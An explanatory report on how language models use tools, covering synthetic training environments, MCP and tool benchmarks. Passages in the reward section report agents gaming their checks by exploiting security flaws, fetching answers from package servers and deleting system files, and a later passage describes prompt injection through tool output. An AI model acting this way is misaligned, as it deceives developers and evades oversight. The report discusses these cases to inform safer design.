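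The other source of tasks was an AI agent that built 1,827 artificial environments. For each one, the agent collected data from the internet into a database and wrote tools to query the database. It then wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution, and made the task harder in stages. The solution could reach the data only through the tools, so the task could be solved with those tools. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks.

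In one of these tasks, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must together cost less than 350 yuan, and other rules apply to cheaper hotels. The model has tools for looking up hotels, restaurants and transport, and one for submitting the plan. Finding a plan that satisfies every rule takes a long search, but a short program can check a plan almost instantly. The tasks were difficult for models at the time. On a random sample of 50, the model that had generated the tasks solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%.

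Artificial tools also avoid some problems of real ones. *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that training on live services is costly and that network delays can make it unstable. Artificial tools also let a model attempt a refund task thousands of times without issuing real refunds.

Some developers write these tools as ordinary programs, while others have a language model invent the results. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses the first approach in 1,000 environments that run on code and databases. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the second in *SynthTools* to produce 73,883 tools and 79,925 checkable tasks. A language model can imitate almost any tool, but it may be inconsistent. For example, a simulated calendar might still return the old time after the agent moves a meeting. A database avoids this and lets the checker inspect the agent's changes directly.

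*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later downloadable model, describes imitation tools that copy the input formats and behaviour of real business software. DeepSeek based them on records from employees and partners who had used its models at work, and turned the models' failures into new training tasks. Several agents attempt each coding task, and another inspects the results for errors and for ways to pass the check without doing the work. The company did not change its training algorithms and credits essentially all of the improvement in this stage to better data and environments. This is its own assessment, but the report also shows that coding benchmark scores kept rising as reinforcement learning continued.

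Artificial tasks can still be unlike real requests because, according to *EnvFactory*, they often resemble rigid lists of instructions. A user might say "move my meeting with Ana" without giving a new time, and expect the assistant to find one or ask. A model trained mostly on complete instructions may get little practice at noticing missing details, and may make them up instead.

### What rewards teach badly

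A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish useful tool calls from unnecessary ones. If an attempt succeeds after five searches when one would have been enough, training makes all five more likely. *Learning When Not to Act* found that without a penalty for unnecessary calls, tool use rose only slightly on maths problems but sharply on factual questions. Its remedy includes having the model attempt questions without tools, to see whether it needs them, and applying a penalty that depends on the difficulty of the question.

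DeepSeek's 2025 model had a similar fault. It often rechecked its work unnecessarily, and on some benchmarks this filled its 128,000-token context window before it could finish, which lowered its scores.

Models also have to learn which calls not to make. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) studies a method in which a model makes its own attempts and gets feedback from another model on each token. In one experiment, the researchers removed all the negative feedback, so training could only make tokens more likely. The model still learned the task it was training on. But on a different benchmark, 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed calls, or 88%, named tools that weren't on the list it had received. This rate isn't typical of deployed models, because the method was deliberately altered, but it suggests that examples of good calls aren't enough to teach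 a model to call only the tools it has.

A harness can reject these calls, but it may not catch a made-up input in the right format. Training will discourage this mistake only if it lowers the reward.

A model may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues wrote that their model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference if it had been able to fill in web forms, and that reinforcement learning would probably have reinforced this if the model had ever done it by chance. They considered the risk very low in their system, which could only search and follow links.

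DeepSeek reported in 2026 that its agents "frequently" attempted such reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the software around them, and some obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages. Others deleted essential system files and, DeepSeek says, unintentionally crashed the environment. The company restricted the agents' access to files and networks, and counted each crash as a failed attempt so that training would discourage crashes.

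A penalty works only when the developer detects the behaviour, though. If the developer doesn't notice a trick, the attempt gets the same reward as an honest success, and training makes the trick more likely. A model with more powerful tools can find more such tricks, so developers need to improve their checks as they give models better tools.

### Does the skill carry over to new tools?

Nobody can train a model on every tool its users might connect, so the value of this training depends largely on whether it helps with unfamiliar tools. Several results suggest that it does. DeepSeek tested its 2025 model on benchmarks whose tools and environments it hadn't used in reinforcement learning. On one of them, Tool-Decathlon, the model completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the best closed model tested. The model could therefore use unfamiliar tools, but it's unclear how much of that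 ability came from reinforcement learning, since its earlier training may have covered similar ones.

*Agent World Model* provides more direct evidence. Its models, trained by reinforcement learning only in artificial environments, did well on three outside benchmarks. Castellani and colleagues trained models of several sizes on records of attempts to use their simulated tools, and the models improved on several benchmarks, including some with real services. They conclude that the skill may transfer to some real environments.

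A model that has learned to search one calendar may find an unseen one easy to use, even if every name is different, but it may have much more trouble with an unseen tool that does something new. *Toolcompass* (2026) found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's internal representations grouped calls for the same application together, even when the calls did different things. Calls with the same function in different applications were further apart. A model that represents tools this way has little basis for applying what it learned about searching emails to searching a music library.

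One possible remedy is to vary the tools during training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) creates a new set of tools for every task, so memorizing particular tools helps little and the model has to learn to use tools from their descriptions. The evidence so far is stronger for new tools that resemble familiar ones than for tools with functions the model has never practised.

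## How did plugins become a shared standard for connecting models to software?

Even when a model can write tool calls, someone has to write the code that links its harness to each calendar, shop or database. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies tried several ways of dividing up that work, and much of the industry settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for these connections.

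### Plugins for ChatGPT

OpenAI launched plugins for its chatbot ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. A plugin let the chatbot use another company's service, such as Expedia for travel or OpenTable for restaurants. The company needed an API, which is an interface that lets other programs use its service. It published a machine-readable description of the API and a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name and purpose. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) includes a sample manifest for a to-do list plugin, with one description for people and another for the model. When a user switched a plugin on, the model received the plugin's documentation and could write calls to the service.

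OpenAI also hosted two plugins of its own. One ran Python code in a sandbox without internet access, and the other could fetch web pages but couldn't submit forms. These limits reflected testers' findings that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI therefore admitted users and developers gradually, from a waitlist.

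OpenAI withdrew plugins a year later. Users could not start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI said that plugins were no longer needed because GPTs could do everything plugins did. GPTs were custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make without programming. There were over 3 million GPTs and slightly more than 1,000 plugins, but comparing these numbers is misleading because every plugin needed a working connection to a service, while a GPT could consist of written instructions alone.

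Plugins had also failed to catch on. Gizmodo reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that they lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted the product as it was. OpenAI later asked for the interview to be taken down. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Rickard paraphrases Altman as saying that many people thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT, but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Rickard also suggests that GPT-4 was too unreliable, because it picked the wrong plugins or failed to link several calls together, and that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. The software developer Simon Willison agreed in a post with the same title, writing that he used OpenAI's own browsing and code plugins every day but hadn't kept using any from other companies.

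Unreliable models were probably only part of the problem, because OpenAI had trouble again when its models were much better. In 2025 it invited companies to build small apps inside ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that six months later there were more than 300, but the apps were hard to find and the companies had limited what the apps could do. A travel company, for example, may not want a chatbot to come between it and its customers, even if the connection works well.

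### Function calling for every developer

Function calling, which OpenAI released on 13 June 2023, let the model work inside other people's apps and call functions that their developers had written. In one example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a user asks "Who are my top ten customers this month?" and the model calls a function that looks up the company's sales.

Every's *GPT-4 Can Use Tools Now* (2023) says developers had already built similar systems with outside software libraries, but that these were often slow and inconsistent. OpenAI had now trained its models to recognize when they needed a function and to write the call in the right form. Every predicted that connecting language models to ordinary software would be a "force multiplier" for AI's existing abilities. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, compared function calling to the invention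 of the transistor and expected years of building to follow. Function calling could give a model access to almost anything a programmer could write, as long as a developer supplied the function.

Some people were alarmed for the same reason. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell worried that letting language models act in the world could bring extinction-level events closer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, argued for banning powerful autonomous systems that act in the world unless their developers could prove them safe.

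OpenAI warned more specifically that untrusted text in a tool's output could make a model take actions its user hadn't intended, as someone had already demonstrated. This is now called prompt injection. OpenAI advised developers to use information only from trusted tools, and to ask the user to confirm before the model sent an email, posted online or bought something. OpenAI had controlled who could build plugins for ChatGPT, but a developer using function calling could ignore this advice and connect a model to a company's email without the confirmation step.

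Function calling also left developers repeating each other's work. Each application needed its own code for each service, even if a thousand other developers had already connected their applications to the same calendar service.

### Software without a connector

Plugins and function calling required someone to provide an interface for programs. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic launched a public beta of computer use, which let its model Claude use a service through the screens designed for people. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was teaching Claude "general computer skills" instead of making a specific tool for each task.

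A model therefore no longer needed a service's cooperation to use it. If a travel company lets ChatGPT search for flights but not book them, a model that operates a browser may still be able to book one on the company's website. The company can try to block automated visitors, though. A direct connection was still worth having where a service was willing to provide one.

### How MCP works

Anthropic published MCP a month later, on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the problem as one of custom connections, since each new source of data required its own. MCP gives AI applications and services a common way to communicate, which involves three kinds of program:

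- The host is the application that a person uses, such as a chatbot or a programming tool. It includes the harness.
- A server is a program that offers a service's tools or data in the standard form.
- A client is the part of the host that communicates with one server. A host that connects to five servers has five clients.

Suppose the office assistant from earlier uses MCP for its calendar and email. Its host creates one client for the calendar server and another for the email server. Each client requests a list of tools from its server, which returns their names, descriptions and schemas. The calendar server's list includes `move_event`. The harness shows the lists to the model. When the model writes a call to `move_event`, the calendar client sends it to the calendar server, which moves the meeting and returns the result. The model writes the same kind of call as it would without MCP,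 so it needs no information about how the harness delivers it.

A server can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. At first, Claude's desktop app supported only local servers. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services, so people could connect them without writing code.

The main advantage of a standard is that developers have to write fewer connectors. Without a standard, connecting 20 applications to 500 services takes 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors. With MCP, each application supports the standard once and each service needs one server, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520 implementations. Adding a new service then takes one server instead of 20 connectors.

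MCP saves work only if several applications adopt it. Connecting one application to 500 services would take 500 connectors without MCP and 501 pieces of work with it. Plugins had this weakness because companies wrote them only for ChatGPT.

Both totals are simplified. Few people need every possible pair of application and service, so 10,000 overestimates the work MCP saves. @IT, a Japanese technology publication, describes the sum of 520 as an ideal that developers can approach. Applications can still treat the same server differently. For example, a server may return a result in two forms, and its developer can't know which one an application will show to the model.

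Zapier, which links business software together, was among the first companies with a ChatGPT plugin. After OpenAI withdrew plugins, Zapier directed its customers to an MCP server, which the company says can perform more than 40,000 actions across over 9,000 apps. Unlike the plugin, the server can work with any AI application that supports MCP.

### Who controls the standard?

When OpenAI launched plugins, it predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI, and was working on one itself. In March 2025 it instead announced support for MCP, a competitor's standard. Building on such a standard is risky because the competitor could later change it to suit its own products.

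In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The new foundation's members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg, according to @IT.

Anthropic's engineers still have influence over MCP. David Soria Parra, who created it at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, was one of its lead maintainers when he co-wrote *The New MCP Roadmap*, a plan for its future, in August 2026 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). But anyone can now propose a change through a public process. Jones (2026), a vice president of the foundation, explains in *MCP Is Growing Up* that a proposal to change the standard needs matching tests before it can become final. Jones argues that shared tests help small projects stay compatible. Without them, the standard could gradually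 come to mean whatever the largest company's software does.

### How widely is MCP used?

Two announcements on 28 July 2026 gave different figures for monthly downloads of the SDKs, the software kits developers use to build MCP clients and servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported "close to half-a-billion" across its main kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Both could describe the same total, such as 480 million, or the counts may cover different dates or kits. Neither announcement explains its method.

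Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Many companies have automated systems that reinstall a program's components each time they test it. Testing one program 50 times a day this way adds 1,500 downloads a month. The fourfold increase is good evidence of growing interest among developers, but it doesn't mean that four times as many people are using MCP.

Counts of servers vary too. The project's official registry had almost 2,000 entries by November 2025, about five times as many as when it opened that September, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP*. A month later the Linux Foundation counted more than 10,000 published servers. The registry includes only servers that someone has added to it, which may explain the difference. Claude's directory listed over 950 in July 2026.

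A few companies have reported how much they use MCP. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, says that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. @IT reports that Pinterest's MCP tools receive about 66,000 calls a month, which Pinterest estimates save its staff around 7,000 hours. That is a little over six minutes per call, which is plausible if most calls replace a manual search, but much too high if the model often needs several calls to answer one question.

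### The 2026 redesign

MCP's early design suited a server on one person's computer better than one with millions of users. A remote server typically opened a session by exchanging introductory messages with the client and issuing an id, which the client included in every later request.

A busy service runs many copies of its server, and a program called a load balancer divides the requests among them. If only the copy that opened a session remembers it, a service that assigns requests at random among ten copies will send nine out of ten to the wrong one. Operators could avoid this by always sending each client's requests to the same copy, or by giving all the copies a shared store of sessions, but both methods made the service harder to run. Google, which co-founded the working group on this problem, says it needed MCP to handle millions of simultaneous queries.

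The specification of 28 July 2026 removed sessions and the introductory messages. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and supported features, so any copy of the server can answer it. Operators can add copies when demand rises and remove them when it falls, as they do with ordinary websites.

Some tasks still require information to be remembered between requests. In an example from Jones, a shopping server creates a basket and returns its id, which the model includes when it adds an item. The model can see the id and use it with several tools, and the harness can record it. But the server's developer has to ensure that only authorized users can use a basket's id and that old ids expire. @IT points out that keeping more of this information in the conversation also takes up space in the model's context window.

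Removing sessions also changed how a server asks the user a question partway through a call. Previously, the server needed a connection that stayed open. Now it returns a request for an answer, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

Servers now specify how long a client may keep their list of tools, so the client doesn't have to fetch it again for every conversation. They also have to return the tools in a consistent order. This can save money, because AI providers can often reuse their earlier processing of a prompt only if the beginning of the text is identical.

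Each request over the web must now also name the tool in its header, the part that network equipment reads first, so a company can block `send_email` at its gateway without inspecting the rest of the message.

Authorization also became stricter. A user typically approves access on a login page, and the client receives a code that it exchanges for access to the account. A client that works with many servers could confuse two login services and send a code to the wrong one. The client must now check which login service issued a code before using it, and must not reuse its credentials with a different login service. These rules protect accounts, but they don't stop a model from following malicious instructions in a document it is allowed to read.

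The changes broke some existing software, and developers who relied on session IDs have to rewrite part of their code. The project has promised to keep features for at least 12 months after it marks them for removal.

### What the project plans next

The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap, last updated on 16 November 2026, sets the next release for 30 March 2027 instead of December 2026. It describes its plans as current thinking, not firm commitments.

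One of the project's priorities is to let an agent act under its own identity or under limited authority from a user. MCP's authorization is designed for a person who is present to approve access in a browser, but the caller may be a program working overnight, or a sub-agent that should have less access than the agent that started it. According to the roadmap, existing servers often rely on keys that people paste in or on long-lived login tokens. Anyone who steals one may be able to use it for months.

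Other plans would let a server notify a client when a long task has finished, so that the client doesn't have to keep checking. They would also let local and remote servers communicate in the same way.

### Agents that deal with agents and shops

MCP works best when an application needs a specific operation. Giving a whole task to another company's agent is harder, because that agent may ask questions, take hours or return only part of the work. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol for this in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and other agents can send it tasks and follow their progress. With Agent2Agent, the office assistant could ask Ana's assistant to agree on a time for the meeting without getting access to her calendar.

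When an agent makes a purchase, the seller also needs to know that the customer approved it. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It lets a chatbot pass a seller a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount, so the seller never receives the customer's card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, uses digitally signed records of what the customer authorized. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the records can help establish whether the customer or the agent made the mistake.

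### Is MCP necessary?

Some developers argue that a model often doesn't need MCP, because it can use command-line tools, which are programs run by typing commands. Training data includes many examples of common commands, so a model may already be able to use them. It can read a program's instructions when it needs them, instead of receiving every description at the start. It can also pass the output of one command directly to another, so that intermediate results, such as a list of a thousand file names, don't enter its context window.

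Written skills are another alternative. In the form Anthropic introduced in October 2025, a skill is a folder of instructions that may also contain scripts. The model first sees only a short description and reads the rest when a task calls for it. A company could use a skill to explain how it books travel, which a list of tools can't do very well.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers accept part of this criticism. They acknowledged the drawbacks of long tool lists in an August 2026 post on the project's roadmap, and they are working on a way for servers to reveal their tools gradually. Applications can already reduce the problem with tool search, so the criticism applies mainly to loading every tool at once.

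The argument for command-line tools is strongest when a programmer is working on their own computer, where the model already has a shell and the program it needs. An MCP server that only repeats the program's commands would add little. But a chatbot on a phone may have no shell. A shell also lets a model do far more than `move_event` does. And it's easier for a travel agency to give its customers' chatbots access to one booking function than to let them run commands on its computers.

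## How much do tools add to what a model can do?

The simplest way to measure what tools add is to give a model the same questions with and without them. Humanity's Last Exam works well for this because a model can attempt its 2,500 questions, which are at the limits of expert knowledge, from memory. A page of notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Anthropic's results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which answered 56.8% of the questions correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools, a gain of about 200 questions.

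In the second setting, the model could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from code. It also had context compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so the model can continue past its usual limit. Compaction happened every 50,000 tokens, and the model could use up to 3 million tokens in total, so some of the gain may come from working longer rather than from the tools.

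Web access also lets a model look up answers to the test, because people discuss the questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources of these discussions. It then had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check the transcripts for answers that Mythos Preview had found online instead of working out, and Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

Claude Mythos 5, the next model, scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a forum user's list of results from its *System Card*. Tools added 5.5 points, compared with 7.9 for Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 did slightly better without tools but no better with them. A model that knows more may gain less from looking things up, but these differences are too small to establish that.

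Some tests make little sense without tools. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. On the same list, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone and 93.3% when several agents shared the search. Using other agents as tools removed almost half of the errors, though several agents can also read far more pages than one.

### How much training is a tool worth?

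A gain of eight points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of eight points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same result:

1. Measure the performance of a model that took an amount of computation C to train, without the tool.
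2. Measure the performance of the same model with the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that performs as well as that without the tool.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if a model with the calculator performs as well as a model without it that was trained using five times as much computation.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from tools using published results and ran no experiments. GPT-J, the model behind Toolformer, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. With its tools, GPT-J beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so on those tests the tools helped as much as increasing training computation more than 20-fold. On general question answering, the equivalent increase was more than 7-fold. On translation there was essentially no gain, even though the model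 could call a translator. Teaching GPT-J to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

The estimate for WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 with a browser, is about 13, but it is harder to interpret. It comes from comparing the effect of using eight times as many human demonstrations with the effect of using a model 13 times larger. Both sides of the comparison had the browser, so the figure measures the value of more training in using it.

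The paper also covers a system that automatically finds stored text similar to what the model is reading. This system gave a gain of 43 on one set of texts and almost none on two others.

When no suitable larger model exists, the researchers sometimes assume that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. In one case, they estimated that a tenfold increase added 15 points. An elaborate agent program called LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler one, which is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the computation. They call this estimate very uncertain because it is based on only two models.

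A high compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training does little for the task. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite false answers, a small GPT-3 improved more from browsing and choosing among several answers than from a more than 200-fold increase in training compute. Browsing may help a great deal here, or larger models may mostly get better at repeating popular mistakes.

The measure doesn't work at all for tasks that a model can't do without tools. No amount of training would let a model without tools move Ana's meeting, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues left out many agent systems for this reason, including one that carried out chemical experiments through a robot. The compute-equivalent gain was a useful rough guide to how much tools helped with question answering in 2023, but it is much less useful for today's agents, whose main use is to act.

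### What code adds in mathematics

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tested how much a Python interpreter helps a model with competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 problems, letting it run code. They compared it with a text-only model on 60 problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 512 especially hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

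| Test | Text, one attempt | Code, one attempt | Text, any of 256 | Code, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH (512) | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The last two columns count a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is right. This measures which problems a model is able to solve at all, while a single attempt measures what a user would normally get. The model with code solved more of the Omni-MATH problems in four attempts (64.4%) than the text-only model did in 64 attempts (62.7%).

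With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems (about 79) only with code and 1.8% (about 9) only without it. The AIME differences are only two and three problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 256 attempts can get some right by luck.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison may mix the effect of code with the effect of extra training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with reinforcement learning, but they label the text-only model in these results as plain Qwen3-8B. If the label is right, only the model that uses code had that training.

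Code might help only because models are bad at arithmetic. To test this, Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how much each problem depended on standard computation versus mathematical insight. The advantage was largest on the most computational problems, but it was still about 9 points on the least computational ones. Extra training could plausibly explain the advantage on those problems instead, because code should matter least there.

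Their examples do show uses beyond arithmetic. In one problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers m and n, each up to 100, for which a certain polygon can exist. It derived an equation from the geometry, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. Testing every pair in words would have taken far too long. Running code makes the calculation exact, but the model still has to choose the right calculation. This program looked only for a change of sign between the ends of two intervals, so it could have missed a pair with two solutions inside one interval.

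### The formal argument

Lin and Xu also give two proofs that code puts more within a model's reach. Both concern the set of responses that a model can realistically produce:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

- x is the problem.
- y is a complete response, including anything a tool returns.
- p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x.
- ε is a threshold below which a response is too unlikely to matter.

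The first theorem states that for some problems and some ε, the set for a text-only model lies strictly inside the set for the same model with a tool. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that assigns a random string of m bits to every input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a problem requires that string. A model with the tool can ask for it, while a model without it has to guess, so

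q(y | x) = p(y | x) · 2^(−m)

where q is the probability without the tool. If the string has 20 bits and the model with the tool succeeds half the time, the model without it succeeds about once in 2 million attempts. Any threshold between those two values separates them.

This proof is about missing information. It applies well to a web search, because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact contents of a page it has never read. It applies less well to ordinary calculation, which a text-only model could in principle work through without a tool.

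The second theorem deals with calculation by adding a length limit. A strategy is feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out in a response that fits. The budget covers the prompt, the model's text and everything that goes to and from the tool. A loop that checks 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Describing every check in words would take at least 10 million tokens, about 600 times the limit in Lin and Xu's experiments. For any budget, some problem is large enough that the description no longer fits but the program does.

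The theorem counts strategies, though, and a different strategy may reach the same answer. A program can add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one at a time. A text-only model can't do that within the limit, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Code is necessary only when no such shortcut exists or the model can't produce it.

The argument also assumes that the data don't have to pass through the model. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which a program can solve in a few lines. But the system has a million coefficients, so writing a program saves very few tokens unless it can read them from a file. Because the budget covers only tokens, a short program that would take a century to run still counts as feasible.

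Both theorems assume that a model with a tool can do everything it could do before, since it can choose not to use the tool. The proof shows that the old responses remain possible, but not that they stay above the threshold. A model that has learned to use code may rarely write the solution it would once have written in words. That could explain some of the nine problems that the model with code lost, although chance could too.

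The argument is convincing within these limits. It explains why a code interpreter can help a model more than a calculator can, and why this advantage should grow with the size of the calculation.

### The program around the model

A model's score also depends on how its harness manages the conversation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's September 2026 results with two harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

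| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The better result also cost less. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

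This is an effect of the harness, which includes more than tools. The change was in how much of its earlier work the model could use on the next turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it retained its reasoning and used compaction.

Comparisons between models can therefore mislead when the harnesses differ. Many news reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The change of harness added the other 37 points.

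ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which did add a tool, a sandbox for running code. Astra used the sandbox to build more tools. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat, predicting the guards' patrols and checking those predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with its human results, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

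### Do small errors add up?

A longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong. If every step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ

If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a model that succeeds on 99% of steps will complete only about 37% of such tasks, assuming the steps are independent. To complete 90% of them, it would need to succeed on about 99.9% of steps.

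Neither assumption holds for real tasks. Errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model never fails on half of its tasks and fails on 2% of the steps in the other half. It fails on 1% of steps overall, but completes about 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly.

Correction matters even more. If the model catches and repairs a fraction r of its errors, each step effectively succeeds with probability

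1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, each step ends up correct 99.9% of the time, so the model completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in mistakes.

Tests and error messages make such repairs possible by showing the model where its program failed. Formal mathematics has an even stricter check. Lean, a program for verifying proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes a system that revises its proofs using Lean's feedback and first proves smaller results that may help. With the model Goedel-Prover-V2, it solved 86.5% of a benchmark's problems using 344 model calls, more than that model solved alone with 512. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2, it solved 82.8% and beat scores that had taken up to 8,192 calls. The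 smaller results probably contributed as well, so the improvement may not be due to feedback alone.

A check can find only the errors it tests for. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) points out that a compiler's result can't show that a formal statement means the same as the original problem. If a model translates "there are infinitely many primes" as "there is a prime greater than 10", Lean will accept the statement and a correct proof of it. Similar cases are common in office work. If the assistant moves Ana's meeting to the wrong Thursday, the calendar reports success, and every later step builds on the mistake.

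### Finishing a long task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 office, creative and technical tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, filing a travel claim, the agent has to read the expense policy, fill in an old-fashioned web portal, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and take an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

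The benchmark gives two scores. Full completion counts only tasks where everything is right, while the partial score gives credit for individual checkpoints, of which a task has 27 on average. These are some of the main results, with up to 500 steps per task:

| Model and setting | Full completion | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72 |
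| Claude Opus 4.7, several calls per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, several calls per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6, one call per step | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $7 |

The best agent earned more than half of the possible credit but finished only about a fifth of the tasks. Which score matters depends on the work. Someone can finish a half-edited video, but a travel claim with one wrong amount may not be paid. Small differences in the completion score mean little, because 4 points is only four or five tasks.

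The two scores also show that the agent's errors are far from independent. If it passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would complete about one task in 11 million. It actually completed one in five, so its successes must cluster heavily in certain tasks.

Models still completed a clearly smaller share of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so length alone may not explain the difference.

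The agents failed mostly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped final checks. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and fixing errors. That share doesn't measure how many errors they fixed, since a good repair can be quick, but another look would have caught many of the failures.

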